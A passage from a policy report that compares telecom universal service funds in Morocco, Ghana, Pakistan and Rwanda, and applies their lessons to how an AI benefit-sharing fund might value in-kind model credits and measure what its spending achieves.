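Morocco, by contrast, gave operators more choice over projects. Under its "pay or play" rule, a company can spend its required 2 per cent of revenue on projects that a government committee puts out to tender, or on its own projects if the committee approves them. An operator with $1 billion of revenue owes $20 million, so if it spends $15 million on approved masts, it pays the remaining $5 million in cash.

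The rule began as a compromise between closing the fund and letting its money lie idle, and it does prevent a large balance from building up. Operators also know their own networks, so they can often find a cheaper way to reach a village than an official could. But the committee has to judge what the masts cost and whether the company would have built them anyway, and the company knows more about both. If the masts really cost $10 million, the company has saved $5 million by inflating its accounts. If it would have built half of them anyway, the fund has paid for masts that the market would have supplied. A small operator that owes $500,000 cannot run a rural building programme and must pay cash, so the choice mainly benefits its larger rivals.

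Okeleke's team lists as one of the rule's advantages that companies benefit directly from their contributions. This is an advantage for the public only if the companies benefit by serving people they would not otherwise have reached.

Ghana gives operators influence through the board of its fund, the Ghana Investment Fund for Electronic Communications. The board includes representatives of all the country's mobile operators, as well as tower companies and equipment suppliers, some of which may want to sell to the fund's projects. The fund's main rural programme is a network of 2,600 planned masts that the operators share. A separate company has a ten-year contract to deliver the network, so no single operator owns it. The telecom regulator and the operators agreed a price for calls and data that start on the shared network. The programme probably could not have worked without the operators,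 because their customers had to be able to use the masts.

The GSMA presents both arrangements as remedies for opaque spending. Its current position, in *Universal service funds* (2024), also favours regular consultation with operators and competitive awards that do not prescribe a technology. This is more balanced than a demand for control, because such awards would expose the GSMA's own members to competition.

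The main objection to giving paying companies votes on a fund's board is that they can monitor its spending without voting. A fund can publish its shortlist, the bids and the reasons for each award, and let operators comment before a tender opens. Board members with votes can also influence the spending decisions. Rival operators will resist attempts to favour one of them, but they share an interest in keeping the levy low and in keeping out newcomers, such as a satellite company or a village cooperative.

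The paying companies may also share an interest in what the fund buys. Africa's usage gap is more than four times its coverage gap, and nearly 80 per cent of the authorities that Okeleke's team surveyed want to spend more on things like phones and training. The team still recommends that funds keep giving priority to infrastructure. Infrastructure money mostly goes to operators and their suppliers, while training money can go to schools and charities.

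The recommendation is defensible, because training is harder to measure, and in a Rwandan scheme some subsidised phones meant for villages ended up in cities. Operators would also gain customers if more people learned to use the internet, so it is not clear which kind of spending serves them better. No study has fairly tested Ghana's board by comparing its awards with those of a similar fund that has no operators on its board. Until one does, it would be prudent to give operators a seat but no vote on awards they could win, or on the conditions for winning them.

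### Meeting an AI duty in credits

An AI company that owed money under a benefit-sharing scheme might prefer to give access to its models, credits for using them, or computing time instead of cash. This would be a version of pay or play, and it has advantages. A company with idle chips can provide computing for little more than the price of electricity, so it may offer much more help in kind than in cash. It can also start at once, without waiting for the recipient to build a data centre. And a government cannot divert model access to other spending, such as army pay.

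Dennis and colleagues add that a cloud provider can adjust or withdraw computing access as needs change, which may reassure governments that worry about misuse. But cash is more flexible, so recipients may value it more than goods or services of the same nominal worth.

The size of the difference depends on how the scheme values the credits. Suppose a company owes $100 million and may pay in credits for its model, counted at the list price of $10 per million tokens. Running the model costs the company $2 per million tokens. Recipients use 60 per cent of the credits before they expire. A rival offers a model that would do the same work for $3 per million tokens.

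| Way of valuing the contribution | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| All credits at list price | 100 |
| Credits used, at list price | 60 |
| Same use bought from the cheaper rival | 18 |
| Company's cost of supplying that use | 12 |

The company has met a $100 million obligation by spending $12 million. With $100 million in cash, the recipients could have bought about 33 trillion tokens from the rival, more than five times the 6 trillion they used.

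The company may also gain customers. Suppose schools and ministries build their software around its model, and when the credits run out they buy $30 million of access a year at list price. Supplying that access costs the company $6 million, so it makes $24 million a year, twice what it gave. Some recipients would gladly pay because the model is useful to them, but others would pay only because they cannot afford to rewrite their software for a cheaper model.

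These numbers are invented, and the gap would be much smaller if running the model cost $9 per million tokens instead of $2. Dennis and colleagues suggest that AI companies may be keeping prices low to win users before they try to make a profit. A company that sold below cost would lose more than the face value of the credits recipients used, but it would also gain users it wanted.

### Safeguards for in-kind contributions

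Valuing credits at cost would remove most of the distortion. The company in the example would have to supply 50 trillion tokens to meet its duty, five times as many as at list price. But like the American phone companies, it would then have a motive to report high costs. If it added $3 per million tokens to its reported cost for training the model and running its offices, its duty would shrink from 50 trillion tokens to 20 trillion.

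The scheme could value credits at only the extra cost of serving the recipients, which an auditor could check against the company's use of chips and electricity. It could also cap that value at the lowest price another customer pays for the same service, which would protect the scheme if the company's costs were unusually high. It should count only the credits that recipients use.

Recipients should also be able to choose their supplier. A scheme could require companies to contribute cash, then give schools, clinics and ministries vouchers that any approved company would accept. A contributing company could then win its money back only by offering something recipients preferred. Governments that want to promote their own country's AI might resist this, partly because they want to steer users towards it. If the scheme accepts credits for a single product instead of cash, it should require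 the company to let recipients take their data elsewhere and to use common technical standards, so that switching stays easy.

For large purchases, the scheme could hold an auction like those for rural masts. It would specify a task, such as helping teachers mark essays in Swahili, and a minimum quality. The company that offered the lowest price for a given amount of work would win. The eligibility rules would matter as much as they do in telecoms. Requiring one of the most capable models might leave three bidders, while testing how well each model marks the essays might admit a dozen, including companies that run freely available models. Safety rules could fairly exclude some of them, but an independent body should set those rules, not the companies that meet them.

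Countries with the least AI capacity may be unable to judge such bids, and Centros Poblados shows what can happen when nobody checks what a bidder submits. Several small countries could buy together through a regional body with a few specialists to assess bids. Countries with little AI capacity will also need electricity, internet connections and teachers, which companies can't supply in tokens, so a scheme might let companies meet at most a quarter of their duty in kind and require the rest in cash.

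O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving companies that sign the Windfall Clause some influence over the spending. The distributor could limit this influence to advice, and publish the advice with its reasons for following or rejecting it. It could also pay suppliers monthly for the computing that recipients use, so that no company receives a large advance. Suppliers would normally meter this use themselves, so the distributor should check their figures against logs kept by a sample of recipients.

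## What the spending achieved

A universal service fund can pay honest builders on time and still change little if hardly anyone uses what they build, or if a company would have built it anyway. Few funds have collected the evidence that would show whether their spending made a difference.

### Targets and the funds that met them

In its 2013 survey for the GSMA, Ladcomm looked for funds that had met their own goals. Of the 64 funds, 22 had set no targets, two were too new to have any, and eight mainly refunded companies' costs, so they had little to set targets for. The other 32 had some kind of target, but only 20 had precise ones. Eight funds were meeting most of their targets.

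Even those eight may have had easy goals. Most targets counted payphones, telecentres, masts or kilometres of fibre, so they measured what was built. A fund that planned 100 telecentres and opened 100 would have met its target even if half of them closed a year later. Ladcomm had reason to suspect closures, because Indonesia's maintenance contract covered only the first year and South Africa's fund opened telecentres and school computer rooms without planning for training.

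Some funds did well. Ladcomm reported that the funds in Chile and Paraguay, both financed from the government's budget, seemed to be achieving their targets. The evidence from Ghana is stronger because it includes usage data. Okeleke's team reports that by June 2023 the fund's shared rural network had about 1,000 of its planned masts and about 1.1 million subscribers had connected to it. Each month they made 35 million minutes of calls and used 180 terabytes of data, or about 32 minutes and 164 megabytes per person, which is a small amount of data. Some of these subscribers already had a phone and used to walk to a signal, so the number of people newly connected is probably lower than 1.1 million.

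### Why results are hard to see

In the African survey, most authorities but few companies said that anyone monitored what the money achieved. Yet 88 per cent of the authorities planned to improve their monitoring, which suggests they knew it was weak.

An audit in Pakistan helps explain how both sides could believe their answers. Ladcomm had praised Pakistan's fund for publishing its coverage targets and regular status reports. Years later, the country's auditor general examined the fund's work for 2023–24. ProPakistani's *USF Spent Rs. 6 Billion on Telecom Projects Without PTA Approval* (2026) reports that the fund had no proper service-quality surveys for 16 finished projects, although its contracts with the operators required them. It had spent 5.97 billion rupees (about $21 million) on these projects. The auditors also found that the fund had neither resolved the 216 complaints it received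 about connections and quality nor passed them to the telecom regulator.

The fund's managers replied that operators had sent regular progress reports and that staff had checked each milestone before paying. The auditors accepted that the fund had monitored construction, but found no evidence that anyone had measured the service. The networks may work well, but nobody has the surveys to confirm it. In December 2024 a government committee asked for the missing reports, which the fund had not supplied by the end of the audit. A contract that held back a tenth of the subsidy, about 600 million rupees, until the survey was done would have given the operators a financial reason to arrange one.

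Outsiders can't easily fill the gap, because the basic statistics are missing too. Only nine of the region's 44 countries have supplied any household data on technology more recent than 2021, according to ITU's *State of digital development and trends in the Africa region* (2025). *Assessing the fund*, an ITU guide for regulators, notes that baselines are also difficult to reconstruct later. By Okeleke's conservative estimate, African funds have collected more than $5 billion since they began, but there is no full study of what any of them achieved.

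### Comparing countries with and without funds

One way around the missing data is to compare whole countries. The UN's Economic and Social Commission for Asia and the Pacific (ESCAP) did this for fixed broadband (internet service over a cable or phone line) from 2010 to 2015. It compared six middle-income countries in the region whose funds had broadband as a goal with the region's other middle-income countries.

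According to ESCAP's *Report on the challenges and opportunities in the implementation of regional broadband* (2018), subscriptions per 100 people grew by an average of 8.3 per cent a year in the countries with universal service funds and 17.4 per cent in those without. At these rates, subscriptions would rise by about half in five years in the countries with funds and more than double in the others. Worldwide, the averages were 9.4 per cent for countries with funds and 15.1 per cent for those without.

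ESCAP's economists also ran a regression, which estimates how one factor relates to another while allowing for other measured differences. Their paper, *The Impact of Universal Service Funds on Fixed-Broadband Deployment and Internet Adoption*, concludes that countries whose funds targeted broadband did no better in fixed broadband or internet growth. The GSMA now cites the study to argue that funds often perform poorly.

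The result suggests that having a fund is not enough to speed up a country's broadband. It is much weaker evidence that the funds' projects failed, for several reasons.

Governments are more likely to create a fund where companies are neglecting large areas, so slow growth may be the reason for the fund rather than its effect. Percentage growth also depends on the starting point. A country that goes from 2 to 4 subscriptions per 100 people in five years grows by 15 per cent a year, while one that goes from 10 to 14 grows by only 7 per cent a year but adds twice as many. ESCAP itself suggested that people may have chosen mobile broadband instead, which a count of fixed lines leaves out.

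A country may also have a fund but spend little of it. India was among the region's countries with a broadband fund, but in 2012–13 the fund paid out only 9 per cent of what it collected. A national average can also hide a local success. If a fund brings 1 million villagers online in a country of 200 million people, the national share of people online rises by half a percentage point.

ESCAP also found that the urban-rural gap had generally widened where data existed. In Turkey, the gap in household internet use grew from 17.9 percentage points in 2008 to 29.4 in 2013. The fund did not close the gap, but the gap might have grown faster without it.

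A fund could better measure what its spending achieved by connecting villages in stages. Suppose it randomly chooses 100 of 200 villages to connect now and connects the rest in two years. If internet use rises from 10 to 30 per cent of people in the connected villages and from 10 to 22 per cent in those still waiting, the fund can take credit for 8 of the 20 percentage points. The method costs little, since most funds cannot build everywhere at once anyway.

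### Competition or targeted projects

The World Bank has tried both main ways of extending telecom service, opening markets to competition and paying for service in places that companies avoid. *Capturing Technology for Development*, a 2011 report by the Bank's Independent Evaluation Group, judged that the Bank's most notable successes came from supporting sector reform and private investment in mobile networks, while targeted efforts to extend access beyond what was commercially viable had been "largely unsuccessful". In its assessment, reform had also served marginalised groups better than the projects designed for them.

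According to the evaluators, whom LIRNEasia quotes, competition lowered the price of calls, handsets became cheaper, and companies began selling prepaid credit in small amounts. Poor people could then afford a phone without any programme aimed at them. The evaluators pointed to the fall in operators' average monthly revenue per user in developing countries, from about $20 in 2002 to about $5 in 2010.

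That figure is only indirect evidence. Revenue per user also falls when existing customers pay less for the same calls, or when people buy a second SIM card, so that one customer paying $10 is counted as two paying $5. The evaluators also had to compare countries that chose reform with countries that didn't, which raised some of the same problems ESCAP faced. But their negative finding was about the Bank's own projects, which makes it more credible.

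"Unsuccessful" may also be the wrong word for some of those projects, because the evaluators found that private phone services had largely superseded them. LIRNEasia's *How evaluations get reported* (2012) argues that successful reform contributed to the failure of the targeted efforts. A payphone made redundant by a mobile company was poor value, but its users still had access to a phone. The lesson for a fund is to wait to see what competition provides before it pays.

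Björkegren's *Competition in Network Industries* offers some evidence on competition, though only from Rwanda. It used call records from nearly the whole mobile network to estimate how much people valued their phones, and then simulated a market in which a second strong company had entered earlier. In the simulation, prices were lower, the companies had more reason to build rural masts, and the gain was worth about 1 per cent of the country's output.

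Governments can also attach conditions to a company's licence. When Brazil sold licences for 3G mobile service in 2007, it combined rich areas with poor ones, so a company that won São Paulo also had to serve unprofitable parts of the northern states. By May 2012 operators had reached 5,564 municipalities, all but one in the country, without any money from Fust, Brazil's idle universal service fund. The figure may overstate the policy's success, since an operator can reach a municipality without covering every village in it.

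This was still a subsidy, though it never passed through a fund. If a licence is worth $500 million and the duty to serve poor areas will lose $100 million, a company will bid about $400 million, and the treasury forgoes about $100 million. The advantage is that no fund balance can go unspent or be diverted. *The Adoption of Network Goods*, another model built on Rwandan call records, found that a rural service requirement lowered the operator's profits but left the country better off overall.

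In the same model, a tax that stops one person from buying a phone also harms the friends and relatives who would have called that person. With these losses included, phone taxes in a growing network cost society up to 3.12 times the revenue they raise. At that extreme, each dollar a fund collected would have to bring more than $3 of benefits to be worthwhile. A levy of 1 or 2 per cent in a mature market should do much less damage, but the benefits of the spending must still outweigh it.

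### What happened to Rwanda's subsidised phones

Device subsidies have a bad reputation because people can sell what they receive. Okeleke's team gave the example of Rwanda, where some of the phones subsidised for selected rural areas ended up in cities. The programme was large, with subsidised phones equal to about 8 per cent of all the mobile phones in the country.

The research behind that example is more favourable. Björkegren and Karaca (2020), in *The Effect of Network Adoption Subsidies*, traced the phones through 5.3 billion records of where and how much people used phones on the dominant network. The published version, *Network adoption subsidies* (2022), found that 85 per cent of the accounts that received a subsidised phone mostly used a rural mast. Recipients also used their phones as much as people who had paid full price, so most of them evidently wanted the phones.

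Some phones left, but far more stayed. Heavy use doesn't prove the subsidy was necessary, because some recipients might have bought a phone soon afterwards. But an early version of *The Adoption of Network Goods* estimated a high social return on subsidising phones, and much of that return went to people who could now call the new owners. Both studies concern ordinary phones used for calls, and a smartphone brings fewer benefits to someone who cannot afford data.

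The study's method could be useful outside Rwanda. The phone company already held the records, so the researchers could check every subsidised phone without sending anyone to a village. A fund that pays for masts could ask phone companies for the same kind of data, with names removed.

### Where the subsidy stops paying

A fund that wants people to use the network should divide the cost of covering each person by the share of newly covered people who will go online. The table does this with approximate costs for the Democratic Republic of Congo, which rise steeply as coverage spreads. It uses a take-up of 10 per cent, which is higher than in many rural areas, and a more optimistic 40 per cent.

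| Share of people already covered | Cost per person newly covered | Cost per user if 10% take it up | Cost per user if 40% take it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | $7 | $70 | $18 |
| 80% | $30 | $300 | $75 |
| 90% | $200 | $2,000 | $500 |
| 95% | $600 | $6,000 | $1,500 |

If the fund instead gave $40 smartphones to people who already have a signal, and one in four recipients became a lasting internet user who would not otherwise have gone online, each new user would cost $160. If take-up near new masts is 10 per cent, phones become the better purchase before coverage reaches 80 per cent. If it is 40 per cent, masts are still better at 80 per cent coverage but not at 90. The one-in-four rate is a guess, and the fund would need to run a trial to measure it.

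Congo also has a cheaper option than either column shows, which is to upgrade existing masts. Most of Africa's recent gains in broadband coverage came from such upgrades. In 2022, 75 per cent of Congo's people had a signal for calls but only 54 per cent had mobile broadband. The 21 per cent with only a signal for calls are probably the cheapest to reach.

Cost per user cannot be the only rule, since it would permanently leave out the most remote people. But $600 is most of a year's average income in Congo, and a family on a distant river might prefer a shared satellite connection and the rest of the money in cash.

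### Who lacks AI

Leading chatbots are available in most countries, so AI's only coverage gap is the one that comes from telecoms. Most people without AI are in something like the usage gap.

According to ITU, mobile broadband covered 86 per cent of Africa's population in 2024, but only 38 per cent used the internet, against 68 per cent worldwide. The other 48 per cent with coverage were offline and could not have used an online chatbot. Internet use was 23 per cent in rural areas and 57 per cent in towns.

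ITU puts the cost of service first among the reasons people stay offline, along with poor digital skills and unreliable connections. An entry-level plan with two gigabytes of data a month cost 4.2 per cent of average income in the median African country, about twice the UN's affordability target of 2 per cent. Phones are expensive too. allAfrica's *Tax-Free Entry Level Smartphones in Africa* reports that taxes and import duties can add more than 30 per cent to the price of a smartphone in many African markets. It also cites a GSMA estimate that phones priced at $30 to $40 could bring up to 70 million more people online south of the Sahara, if coverage and skills also improved. The estimate may be generous, because the companies the GSMA represents would gain those customers.

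AI has a language barrier that phones did not have. Two people could talk on a phone in any language from the day it was switched on, whether or not they could read. How well an AI model works depends on its training data, and developers have far more text and recordings in English than in most African languages.

### Will cheap and open models do the job?

There is a good case for leaving the rest to the market. Competition among phone companies did more for poor people than the projects meant to help them, and AI companies compete hard on price. Some developers also publish open models that anyone can download and run without paying for access. On this view, a benefit-sharing fund would spend years organising something people could soon get for almost nothing.

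This is probably right about the price of AI itself, but that price is a small part of what a poor person would have to pay. Someone with an average income of $1,000 a year who asks a chatbot 30 questions a day, each using 500 tokens, would pay about $5.50 a year for the AI at $1 per million tokens.

| Item | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Data plan at 4.2% of income | $42 |
| $40 phone that lasts three years | $13 |
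| AI use | $5 |
| Total | $60 |

If competition made the AI free, this person would save about $5, whereas cutting the price of data to the UN's target would save $22. By the usual rule of thumb, a person on this income spends about $20 a year on telecoms, so even if the AI were free, the bill would be nearly three times that. Someone who sent only text could manage with much less data, and a fund could pay operators to carry that traffic free, as Morocco's fund has done for some educational websites. The fund would have to avoid favouring one company's chatbot.

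Competition in phones also worked partly because a company had to build masts to win customers in a new area. An AI company doesn't have to bring electricity to a village, and would gain little from doing so. It also has little commercial reason to record and transcribe speech in a language with 500,000 mostly poor speakers. But once somebody has paid for the recordings and published them, every developer can train on them at little extra cost, so a single grant could serve many models for years.

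Cheap AI models can weaken some of the barriers to take-up. People who cannot read could speak to an assistant, and people who found nothing useful online might find a reason to buy data. Higher take-up could also extend coverage. In the six countries that Okeleke's team modelled, take-up of 40 per cent would make nearly full coverage profitable. An assistant that gave good farming advice in the local language might do more for coverage than a levy, though nobody has yet shown that an assistant would raise take-up that much.

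Not everyone needs a device. Ladcomm's favourite alternative to a fund was Bangladesh's village phone programme, which lent villagers, mostly women, money to buy mobile phones so they could sell calls to their neighbours. The programme had over 280,000 operators by the end of 2006. A nurse or farm adviser with an AI tool could serve a village in the same way. Where the internet connection is poor, a clinic with electricity could run an open model on its own computer.

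A benefit-sharing fund that mostly bought credits for ordinary chatbots would be spending money on the part of the problem that competition is already solving, much as some access projects paid for phones just before mobile companies arrived. Credits make more sense for the most expensive systems, such as those a university might use for medical research. For most people, the money would do more good if spent on devices, data, language support and training.

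### What a fund for AI should count

The choice of measure decides what a fund will look for. Four candidates come up most often, and each has a telecom counterpart.

| Measure | In telecoms | For an AI tutor in schools | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| People reached | People within range of a mast | Pupils whose school has a licence | Whether anyone uses it |
| Use | Calls and data on the new network | Pupils who still use it after a year | Whether it helps them |
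| Income or learning | Farmers' earnings | Test results compared with similar schools | Slow and expensive to measure |
| Local capacity | Local staff who can keep the mast running | Teachers and engineers who can run or replace the system | Whether poor people benefit |

Suppose a fund spends $10 million to give an AI tutor to schools with a million pupils. It can announce that it reached each pupil for $10. If 300,000 of them use it regularly, the cost is $33 per user. A survey of similar schools outside the programme might suggest that 120,000 of those pupils would have used a free chatbot anyway. The fund would then have added 180,000 users at $56 each, more than five times the cost it announced.

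Funds should aim to measure the difference their money made. The first test of public funding in *Introduction to USF and Evaluation and impact of USF projects* (2024), from a workshop for telecom officials, is whether the money would achieve something that would not have happened without it. This test is harder to apply to AI than to phone masts, because cheap AI services are spreading quickly and last year's comparison goes out of date. A fund for schools would have to survey the schools it did not help as often as the ones it did.

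Usage is a good basis for routine payments to suppliers because a fund can check it every month. But a pupil who has an AI tutor write every essay uses it a great deal and may learn less. The fund should therefore also test results in a sample of schools, and stop paying for products that people use without benefit. Cash payments to people are easier to judge because the money is itself the benefit, so the fund mainly has to show that it arrived.

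Capacity is the right goal for the UN's proposed fund, but one of the fund's markers of basic capacity is a national strategy, which a consultant can write in a few months. A better test would be whether the specialists trained with a grant still work in the country two years after it ends, and whether the ministry could then change supplier without outside help.

Paying for use has a serious side effect because the cheapest new users are people in cities who already have a phone, and a fund judged by cost per user will reach them first. A farmer without electricity might cost 20 times as much. The fund could set a separate price for each group, such as $10 for a new user in a town and $200 for one in a village without power, and publish its results for each. It would have to fix those prices before it knew how many people it could reach, and justify them to donors, who would see the average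 cost rise.
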